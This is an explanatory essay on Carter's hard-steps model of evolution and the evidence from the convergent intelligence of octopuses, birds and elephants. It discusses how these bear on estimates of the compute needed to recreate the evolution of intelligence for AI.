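Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), illustrates a hard step with dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but the chance of getting them in a dozen throws is only about 24%, so doing so counts as a hard step.

Suppose a step has the same small chance of happening every year, and that its average waiting time *α* is much longer than the habitable period *T*. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* gives Carter's formula for the chance that it has happened by time *t*:

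chance by time *t* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*α*) ≈ *t*/*α*

Now consider only the planets where the step happened before time ran out:

chance by time *t*, given success by *T* ≈ (*t*/*α*) ÷ (*T*/*α*) = *t*/*T*

The waiting time *α* cancels out. On planets where a step happens, it happens on average halfway through the habitable period, whether its average waiting time is 100 billion years or 100 trillion.

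If there are *n* hard steps in a fixed order, their dates on successful planets are like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 intervals, including the time left after the last step. Each interval has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1), however hard the individual steps were.

Hanson (1998) demonstrates this with locks in *The Great Filter*. Someone has one hour to open five combination locks in order by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. Most attempts fail, but Hanson calculated the average time spent on each lock in the rare successes.

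| Lock | Average time with no limit, in hours | Average time in successful attempts, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take about as long as they normally would. The four-dial and five-dial locks take equally long, although the five-dial lock is ten times as hard. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an average time of a million years would take about as long as those two in the successful attempts.

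The intervals are equal only on average. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the six intervals average about 920 million years, but the shortest averages about 150 million and the longest more than 2 billion. It is therefore not surprising to find two hard steps fairly close together.

*Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that Carter treated the steps as independent, when each may be possible only after the one before. Five independent steps can happen in 120 different orders, so requiring one particular order makes success 120 times less likely. But on planets that succeed, the dates of the steps still look like random points on a line.

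### How many hard steps there could have been

The time left in the habitable period after humans appeared limits the number of hard steps. Among planets that complete all *n* hard steps within a habitable period of length *T*, the chance that the steps are complete by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*. Intelligence should therefore appear closer to the end of the period if there are more hard steps.

Carter thought humans had appeared about halfway through the time available. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he put the upper limit at three hard steps. He favoured one or two, because with three or more we should expect to have appeared closer to the end.

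Later climate models lowered the estimate of the Earth's remaining habitable time to between 1 and 1.9 billion years, according to Mills and colleagues. Hanson used 1.1 billion, which means about four fifths of the habitable period has passed. He found that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so this early.

| Hard steps | Successful planets this early, if half the period has passed | Successful planets this early, if four fifths has passed |
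|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 14 | 0.006% | 4% |

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were fewer than eight hard steps. But with seven steps, there is a 21% chance of finishing with at least as much habitable time left as Earth has, which is too high to make seven a firm limit. On Hanson's figures, the chance doesn't fall below 5% until there are fourteen steps. The limit also depends on how long the Earth will stay habitable. If 1.9 billion years remain, the chance for seven steps falls to under 9%.

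Shulman and Bostrom note that delays between steps, such as the wait for oxygen, make the limit stricter. If such delays totaled a billion years, the hard steps had to fit into the remaining 4.5 billion, of which 3.4 billion had passed when humans appeared. The chance for seven steps would then be 14% instead of 21%.

Extinctions loosen the limit. Carter's model assumes that evolution never loses a completed step, but an asteroid could wipe out every species that had taken it. Planets where intelligence evolved would then tend to be those that completed the vulnerable steps close together, before a disaster could undo them. The model would therefore underestimate the number of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer period without disasters also gives more time to complete the steps.

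Even a loose limit on the number of hard steps means that hundreds or thousands of lucky breaks could not have sped up the evolution of intelligence evenly over the last few billion years. If they had, intelligence would have appeared much closer to the end of the habitable period. Between the few hard steps, ordinary evolution must have been enough to produce roughly the progress we see.

The model also gives some evidence that intelligence does not evolve very easily. Shulman points out that if intelligence had appeared in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period, we would have had good reason to think it evolves easily. It took four fifths of the period, so he concludes that it is not very easy to evolve, though he still allows that there may have been no hard steps.

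### Hard steps after each starting date

The same model gives the chance that two hard steps came close together. If the intervals follow Carter's pattern, the chance that one hard step came less than *g* years after the previous one is:

1 − (1 − *g*/*T*)^*n*

For five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance of a gap under 6 million years is 1 − (1 − 0.0011)^5, or about 0.5%. The chance of a gap under 540 million years, the time since the Cambrian period began, is about 40%.

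The table applies the formula to each starting date. It shows the chance that the second-to-last hard step came after that date, assuming that the last one happened close to the present.

| Starting date | Years ago | With 3 hard steps | With 5 hard steps | With 7 hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons | 600 million | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| Vertebrates | 500 million | 25% | 38% | 49% |
| Primates | 65 million | 4% | 6% | 8% |
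| Hominin split | 6 million | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that there has been at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees. Shulman also thinks it unlikely that there has been more than one since the first primates. The limit is much weaker for earlier dates. If there were five hard steps in total, two since the first neurons would not be surprising, and the chance of three or more would be about 9%.

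These figures limit the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A single hard step in the hominin period might have had a chance of one in a thousand or one in 10^20, and its date would look the same either way. Even one hard step after the split could therefore require a very large correction to the hominin total.

To judge whether human intelligence required a hard step, the relevant time is how long the step had been possible before hominins completed it. Yudkowsky argues that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for a plausible hard step, but the step may have been possible for much longer than that. If many kinds of animals with fairly complex brains could have started on the path to human intelligence, it may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years, which is a normal wait for a hard step.

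If only primates could have evolved human-level intelligence, the wait was at most 65 to 80 million years. With five hard steps, the chance of such a short wait is 6 or 7%. The timing is therefore some evidence against the view that getting from ape to human was the hard part, unless other animals could also have taken that step.

*Computation complexity of AGI design* offers another defense of a late rise of intelligence. It supposes that intelligence has two parts that work together. The hard part contains most of the complexity, and its appearance was the hard step. Ordinary selection can improve the easy part without exceptional luck. If the hard part appeared long before humans, the rapid changes in hominins could have come from improvements to the easy part.

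Shulman's suggestion that an early nervous system was unusually easy to extend fits the same pattern. He concludes from the shortage of late hard steps that an AI as capable as a mouse or a chimpanzee might be followed soon by one as capable as a human. That would follow only if the AI could be improved as readily as animal brains were.

### Which steps may have been hard

The model limits the number of hard steps but doesn't identify them. Mills and colleagues describe three criteria for identifying them, which the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986. A hard step must have happened only once in the history of life, be essential for intelligence, and depend on many genes. Barrow and Tipler added the last criterion because a trait can seem unique when every other lineage that had it has died out. They thought a trait that depends on many genes would be unlikely to disappear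 without leaving traces in later species.

Mills and colleagues collected eight published lists of proposed hard steps and merged overlapping entries. The eukaryotic cells in the table are complex cells with a nucleus, like those of animals and plants.

| Proposed hard step | Number of lists, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 |
| Eukaryotic cells | 6 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 |
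| Animals with many cells | 4 |
| Rise of oxygen in the air | 2 |
| Fermentation of glucose | 1 |
| Respiration with oxygen | 1 |
| Precursor of the eye | 1 |
| Chordates, the group that includes vertebrates | 1 |
| Internal skeleton | 1 |
| Ecosystems on land | 1 |
| Animal intelligence | 1 |
| *Homo sapiens*, human intelligence or civilisation | 8 |

Of the 40 entries in the lists, 27 are about steps that probably came before the first neurons, if the origin of animals is included. Another eight are about humans. Only five fall in between, and they come from two lists, Barrow and Tipler's and one that the planetary scientist Christopher McKay published in 1996. The other six lists have no hard step between the first animals and humans.

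Carter's list grew from two steps in 1983 to six in his later paper. Mills and colleagues merge the six into four: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals, and humans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare. They listed four steps, which become three if sexual reproduction is merged with eukaryotic cells: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, and human intelligence.

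Another approach starts from a standard list of major evolutionary transitions, in which organisms began to store information differently or combined into larger units. Hanson used this approach in 1998, and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson used it in 2008. Mills and colleagues call it a category error, because biologists drew up the list for a different purpose. For example, the list includes insect colonies, which did not lead to humans.

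Hanson also looked in the fossil record for major changes at roughly equal intervals, as the model predicts. He found five periods:

- about 0.5 billion years from the cooling of the Earth to the earliest signs of life;
- 2.0 billion to the first large, complex cells;
- 0.8 billion to a sharp increase in the pace of evolution, perhaps because of sex;
- 0.5 billion to the first substantial fossils of life with many cells;
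- 0.6 billion to the present.

Only the last of these periods lies within the time since the first neurons.

Hanson (1998) points out in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that the early origin of life is compatible with a hard first step. If five hard steps occurred within 5.5 billion years, there is a 38% chance that the first took less than 0.5 billion years.

Regular spacing is weak evidence for Carter's model, because researchers have looked for events that fit it. Mills and colleagues considered the five most popular steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans. The four gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. If these were hard steps, the standard deviation should usually be almost as large as the average. The five events are therefore more evenly spaced than the model predicts,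 perhaps partly because people chose them for their spacing, though with only four gaps the difference could be chance.

### Changing environments as an alternative

Carter saw no particular reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed if it normally evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues reply that scientists who study the Earth's past can offer several. The early Earth couldn't support people, or even animals, and suitable conditions took billions of years to develop. On this account, there may have been no hard steps.

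Oxygen is their main example. The air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it didn't settle near today's level until 420 to 400 million years ago. Eukaryotic cells and animals need some oxygen, so neither could have appeared during the first half of the Earth's history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need 53 to 59% of the present level. A fire in the open air needs about 88%, so a civilisation that depended on combustion would also have been impossible before the late rise.

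By these figures, the Earth has reliably had air that people could breathe for only the last 9% of its history. It is therefore unsurprising that humans appeared late, even if intelligence evolves quickly once conditions allow it.

Other conditions would have to explain the earlier steps. Life needed liquid water and perhaps an end to heavy meteorite impacts. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen may have been impossible until the seas cooled below about 70°C, the highest temperature at which the bacteria that perform it can grow. But many climate models put the early oceans at 0 to 40°C, which would have been cool enough for these bacteria. Researchers also disagree about how much oxygen the first animals needed, and therefore about whether low oxygen delayed them.

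Mills and colleagues offer two explanations for why each step happened only once if the steps were easy. The first species to take a step may have filled the available niches and kept others from following, or it may have destroyed the conditions that made the step possible. The origin of life could be an example of the second, since life seems to have needed oxygen-free air to begin, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air.

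The other explanation is that a step happened several times but only one set of descendants survived. Plants and algae carry out photosynthesis with structures that descend from captured bacteria. This capture, more than a billion years ago, seemed unique until biologists found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently captured a different bacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species descended from this later capture are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably not know that the step had happened twice.

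Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model, and they propose testing the alternatives by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If life is hard to start, signs of it should be rare even on planets like Earth. If life is easy to start but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is hard to evolve, many planets should show signs of life but no oxygen. If no steps are hard, oxygen and signs of technology should both be common on older planets.

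Mills and colleagues' account explains why humans came late, but not why the air took billions of years to become breathable, rather than millions or trillions. They argue that once photosynthesis released oxygen, its rise to modern levels may have been only a matter of time. They also note that other planets might go through the same changes faster or slower, and that nobody knows whether Earth's pace was typical. If Earth was lucky that oxygen rose before the planet became uninhabitable, the improbable step was geological rather than biological.

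### What the two accounts imply for the search

The oxygen argument explains least about the period in which the starting dates fall. Breathable air was reliably available about 400 million years ago, but *Homo sapiens* appeared only in the last few hundred thousand years. Low oxygen can't explain that delay. Either the brain took that long to evolve by ordinary selection, or some other condition or a hard step slowed it.

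A late rise in oxygen would also strengthen the limit on recent hard steps. Suppose animals like us could first live 400 million years ago and will be able to for another billion years. Only 29% of that window has passed. If two hard steps had to happen in that window, only 8% of successful planets would have completed them this early, and with three, only 2%. The chance that two hard steps came within 6 million years of each other would still be under 1%.

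If Mills and colleagues are right, no starting date needs a correction for hard steps, but a count from the first neurons would include some nervous activity from when the air still had too little oxygen for people. Leaving out everything before 400 million years ago would reduce Cotra's total by about a third, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

If Carter is right, a count needs a correction only for the hard steps after its starting date. The published lists contain few hard steps between the first neurons and the first primates, so they give little support for starting the count with the vertebrates or primates instead of the first neurons.

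Neither account covers luck that depends on a single chance. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps* distinguishes "try-try" steps, which evolution can keep attempting, from "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail for good. Carter's model applies only to try-try steps. A planet's distance from its star is a simple case of a single chance, since a planet that forms in the wrong place doesn't get another.

Shulman and Bostrom describe how the same could be true of brains. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but few of the possible designs can evolve into something like a human brain. Whichever design appears first fills the available niches and prevents the others from evolving. Most planets would then be stuck with a poor design, while the few with a good one would have a fossil record much like ours. Those few planets would have been lucky in their first nervous systems, but their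 fossil records would contain no long delay as evidence of that luck.

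## What repeated evolution of intelligence shows

The date of a past step is weak evidence of how hard it was, but clever animals outside our own line provide another kind of evidence. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee crows that make tools or octopuses that learn by watching. Shulman and Bostrom therefore use convergent evolution to judge how easily such abilities evolve. This evidence counts even under the self-sampling assumption, which otherwise doesn't settle how likely intelligence is to evolve.

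A simple model shows how strong the evidence could be. Suppose that on planets with people, clever animals also evolve in other lineages *m* times on average, independently of one another.

| Average number of other clever lineages, *m* | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 2 million |

Finding two such lineages multiplies the odds of the top row over the bottom row by about 1.6 million. The model's figure is too high because real lineages share ancestors and are never fully independent.

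Shulman and Bostrom put the point more cautiously. Someone who knew nothing about other animals would assign some probability to the idea that memory, complex learning or tool use was the great barrier to human intelligence. Finding these abilities in several lineages removes that possibility, which lowers the overall probability that intelligence is hard to evolve.

### Octopuses, birds and elephants

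The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe this ancestor, which humans and octopuses share with nematodes and earthworms, as a tiny, wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. An octopus today has about 500 million neurons, between a rat's 200 million and a marmoset's 630 million, though roughly two thirds of them are in its arms.

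In 1992 the biologists Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one. Untrained octopuses watched from a neighbouring tank and then faced the same choice. They mostly attacked the colour they had seen the others attack, and learned this faster than the first group had through reward and punishment. The watchers may only have become interested in one colour, which would be less impressive than imitation. Wild octopuses also use tools. Some in Indonesia carry coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later hide inside them.

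The last common ancestor of humans and birds lived 300 to 324 million years ago. In the best-known experiment on crows, researchers in Oxford placed a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave a New Caledonian crow named Betty a straight piece of wire. Without being trained to do so, she bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out, and she repeated this in nine of ten trials. Biologists later found that wild New Caledonian crows often bend the twigs they use as tools, so Betty may have adapted an existing habit instead of inventing a method.

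An experiment by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton suggests that scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, use their own experience as thieves to anticipate theft by others. The jays hid food either in private or while another jay watched. Those that had been watched moved their food to new places afterward, but only if they had stolen food themselves in the past.

*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a review, compares the abilities of crows and parrots to those of chimpanzees, although the birds' brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. The birds' neurons are small and tightly packed. A raven has about 2.2 billion, and a blue-and-yellow macaw has 3.1 billion in a brain of 21 grams. The macaw has half as many neurons as a macaque monkey, in a brain with a quarter of the mass.

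Elephants are closer relatives of ours, with a last common ancestor about 100 million years ago. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues put a large mirror in an enclosure with three Asian elephants and painted a white cross on each one's head, where they could see it only in the mirror. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched the cross with her trunk while facing the mirror. She ignored a second, invisible mark, so she wasn't reacting to the feel of the paint. One success in three is modest evidence, but a review that Shulman and Bostrom cite also describes tool use, a sense of number and empathy in elephants, and concludes that they are comparable to the great apes.

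An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and only 5.6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a human. Elephants reached these numbers without the scaling rule that lets primate brains add neurons with a relatively small increase in size.

These cases show that clever animals are fairly likely on a planet like ours, but they don't show that any particular lineage is likely to produce them. Roughly 30 living phyla, the main divisions of the animal kingdom, descend from the wormlike ancestor. Octopuses belong to one of them, the molluscs, while crows and elephants belong to ours. If we leave out our own phylum because its success was guaranteed, about one in 30 produced an animal like the octopus.

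An engineer who simulated one lineage at a time might therefore need about 30 attempts to get that far. Even if each attempt took as much computation as the whole human line, the lineage-only total, counted from the first neurons, would rise only from 2 × 10^32 to 6 × 10^33 FLOP. The all-animals count needs no such correction because it already includes the lineages that failed. The figure of 30 is crude, since some phyla contain a handful of species and others more than a million.

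### Whether birds and mammals built their brains separately

Birds are an independent case only if they didn't inherit their advanced brain circuits from an ancestor they share with mammals. In mammals, birds and reptiles, sensory information passes through three groups of neurons in the pallium. One group receives the signals, another combines them, and the last sends the result to other parts of the brain. Some researchers have inferred from this similarity that the common ancestor already had this circuit.

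Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* by comparing how the circuit forms in chicks, mice and geckos. They reasoned that an inherited circuit should still grow from the same part of the embryo by the same programme. To find out when each neuron formed, they injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that cells take up as they copy their DNA before dividing.

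In the part of the chick forebrain whose wiring most resembles the neocortex, the neurons that receive signals form first. In the mouse cortex, other neurons form before the receiving ones, and those that combine signals form last. The chick and mouse circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic pallium. A second candidate counterpart to the neocortex in the chick forebrain follows yet another order. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately.

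The geckos complicate this conclusion because they have one circuit that forms as in mammals and another that forms as in the chick. The mammal-like circuit might preserve something from the common ancestor, in which case mammals inherited part of the arrangement.

Two other papers published in *Science* in 2025 compared the cells themselves. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues used catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. Excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons and carry signals between the three stations, are similar in the hippocampus but have diverged in most of the rest of the pallium. One exception is a group of bird neurons that matches neurons in the deep layers of the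 mammalian cortex.

Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared cell types in birds and mammals by their enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active. Each cell type has a characteristic combination of enhancers, which the researchers trained a neural network to recognise. Inhibitory neurons and cells other than neurons were very similar in birds and mammals, while excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees.

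In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a coauthor of the study on chicks, mice and geckos, compares its result to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison fits all three studies well. Birds and bats inherited front limbs from a common ancestor but evolved them into wings separately. Similarly, birds and mammals inherited many kinds of cells but seem to have evolved much of their advanced brain circuitry separately.

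The finished brains have some features in common. *Conscious birds*, another review, describes how researchers used polarised light to map nerve fibres in the bird forebrain and found layers and columns like those of the mammalian cortex. These occur only in the areas that process the senses. The areas that combine information, which probably matter more for intelligence, lack this pattern. They nevertheless resemble their mammalian counterparts in other ways. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that evolved separately in birds and mammals:

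- many neurons in the areas that combine information;
- a region that works like the prefrontal cortex;
- a dense supply of dopamine to these areas;
- patterns of nerve activity that support working memory.

Birds and mammals evolved advanced forebrains from the basic vertebrate brain largely independently, so evolution from early vertebrates to crows and monkeys probably did not require exceptional luck. If both groups had inherited advanced forebrain circuits from a common ancestor, birds would be much weaker evidence for this, because the difficult part might have happened only once.

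### One origin of neurons or two

Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that nervous systems had evolved only once. Evidence from comb jellies has since made this less certain. Comb jellies, also called ctenophores, are transparent sea animals with nerves and muscles, while sponges have neither.

If the sponge line separated from all other animals first, neurons probably evolved once, after the split. If the comb jelly line separated first, neurons may have evolved twice, or the first animals may have had them and sponges later lost them.

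*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) compares which genes sit together on the same chromosome in animals and in three of their single-celled relatives. In seven cases, comb jellies kept an arrangement found in at least one single-celled relative, while sponges, jellyfish and animals with matching left and right sides shared a newer one. In four of these cases, two groups of genes had ended up on one chromosome and then become mixed. Evolution is very unlikely to separate them again, just as shuffling is very unlikely to separate two mixed packs of cards. The simplest explanation is that comb jellies were the first group to branch off from the other animals.

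Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, disputes the statistics of Schultz and colleagues, who shuffled the genes of every species at random to see how often similar groups would appear by chance. This method treats related species as independent, so adding an exact copy of one species to the data would make the groups look more significant without adding any information.

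Copley's own test supported only two of the proposed chromosome fusions in a comparison with one single-celled relative, and three in a comparison with another. The two supported in both comparisons show little mixing in the sponge, so they are not the nearly irreversible kind. Schultz stands by the study, according to Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026).

In November 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published an analysis of gene sequences that placed sponges at the root of the animal tree, but Science retracted it three months later at their request. Thorp (2026), in *Retraction of Research Article*, explains that unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies had biased one of the measures, and that the software couldn't properly handle part of the analysis. Casey Dunn, who uncovered the errors with colleagues, told Scientific American that the corrected data strongly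 support placing comb jellies at the root instead.

The problem is difficult because the first two splits may have been less than five million years apart, which left little time for telltale genetic changes. Another 600 million years of evolution has since overwritten many of them. The evidence currently favours comb jellies, but that could change again.

The anatomy of comb jellies bears more directly on whether neurons arose twice. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of a young comb jelly's nerve net in three dimensions. The five nerve-net neurons in their sample were fused into one continuous structure with no synapses between them, whereas neurons in most other animals are separate cells. The net did have synapses with other cells, such as those that drive the swimming hairs.

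Fused neurons alone are weak evidence that neurons originated separately in comb jellies. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* argues that neurons arose twice, but it regards the fused net as a later specialisation and bases its case on comb jellies' unusual synapse structure, their distinctive signalling molecules and their lack of several chemical messengers common in other animals. Unusual connections also occur outside comb jellies. *Revisiting nerve nets* reports that researchers found no synapses among 20 connected neurons in the inner net of *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish, although its neurons appear to be separate cells.

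Burkhardt and colleagues leave open whether neurons evolved twice. That seems right, because comb jellies could have inherited neurons and changed them almost beyond recognition. If neurons did evolve twice, early animals were probably not very unlikely to evolve them. An earlier step could still have required luck, because the neurons of comb jellies and other animals control their electrical activity with similar channels, which they may have inherited from the same ancestor.

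### Three doubts about the inference

Shulman and Bostrom raise three doubts about using clever animals as evidence that human intelligence was easy to evolve. One is that the brains of crows or octopuses may work in ways that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence.

This doubt is not very strong for birds. Their brains resemble ours in the four features listed above, and their neurons take up little space. At a macaw's density, 86 billion neurons would weigh about 570 grams, which is far less than a human brain but around half the weight of the whole macaw. The need to fly, rather than a flaw in the brain's design, could therefore explain why no bird has a brain that large. However, nobody knows whether such a large brain could have the same density.

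The doubt is stronger for octopuses. Most of their neurons are in their arms, and many species live for only a year or two, which gives them little time to benefit from what they learn. Elephants live for decades and have more neurons than we do, but so few are in the cortex that the total is a poor guide to how intelligent animals with that brain design could become. Experiments such as Betty's test what an animal can do now, but they can't show whether a larger version of its brain would do science.

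Alternatively, the common ancestor of these animals may have had a rare advantage. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which evolved in many lineages and look very different in humans, octopuses and flies, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and control genes such as *PAX6*, which their common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of the early nervous system might similarly have made large brains possible later. The inhibitory neurons that birds and mammals share show that separately evolved circuits can contain older, inherited parts.

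Any such advantage was not enough by itself, since nematodes and earthworms inherited it too. Comb jellies could offer a small test if their neurons have a separate origin. They have had as long to evolve as any other animals and still have nerve nets instead of large brains, as one would expect if their design were hard to extend. But jellyfish, whose neurons share an origin with ours, also have nerve nets. A drifting way of life may explain both cases.

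The remaining doubt is that if it is easy to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's, other species might be expected to have done it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that humans may have prevented this by causing mass extinctions and occupying the niche of the dominant tool user. Most of the clever animals they discuss can handle objects, with whales and dolphins as possible exceptions, so another species that reached human-level intelligence first might have blocked us in the same way.

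A rough calculation supports their reply. Suppose that on a planet with animals like crows, a new lineage reaches human intelligence every 50 million years on average. The chance that a second one does so within 2 million years of the first is about 4%, so the first would usually be alone. If the average wait were 50 billion years instead, it would almost certainly be alone. We would probably see no rivals in either case, so their absence is very weak evidence about how hard the last step was.

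The fact that no species reached human intelligence tens of millions of years ago is also weak evidence, because if one had, its descendants would probably be the ones asking the question. Neanderthals, whom Shulman includes in his chart of clever animals, can't settle the matter either. Their brains were as large as ours, but they shared most of the hominin line's history with us and inherited much of their brain growth from our common ancestors.

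### Which starting dates gain support

Shulman concludes that one of three things must be true. Human intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the wormlike ancestor. It may be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. The amount of search an engineer would need depends on which of these is true.

| Explanation | Count from the first neurons | Count from the hominin split |
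|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence evolves easily from the wormlike ancestor | No correction for luck | No correction for luck |
| The last step to humans was hard | Small correction unless the odds were below about 1 in 150,000 | Correction in full |
| The ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend | Correction unless the engineer starts with the same advantage | No correction if the engineer's substitute for an ape shares the advantage |

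If each run of the last stage, starting from a saved simulation of apes, had about a 1 in 150,000 chance of producing intelligence, repeating it until it succeeded would take about as much compute as Cotra estimates for all of evolution since the first neurons.

Repeated evolution of intelligence therefore strengthens the case for counting from the first neurons. It makes it less likely that getting from simple nervous systems to animals like crows took great luck, and the total is large enough to allow for a fair amount of luck after that. The case would still be weaker if the first nervous systems themselves depended on luck. A second origin of neurons would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't show that both kinds could lead to a large brain.

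Repeated evolution gives mixed support for starting the search with the vertebrates. Birds and mammals show that the vertebrate brain was a good base for intelligence, but octopuses can learn and use tools without it. An engineer who lacks that brain plan may have other ways to reach a similar level of intelligence, which weakens the case for starting the search when the vertebrate brain appeared.

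The repeated evolution of intelligence most weakens the case for starting the search with the primates. Crows and parrots match many primates in intelligence without a primate's cortex, and elephants rival apes without the primate scaling rule, so neither feature seems to have been necessary to reach that level. They may still have been necessary to go beyond it, since the only lineage known to have done so had both.

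A count that starts at the hominin split isn't weakened in the same way, because no other lineage has repeated the last step. But that also means the total could depend on luck, because we can't rule out from living animals that the step was very unlikely.
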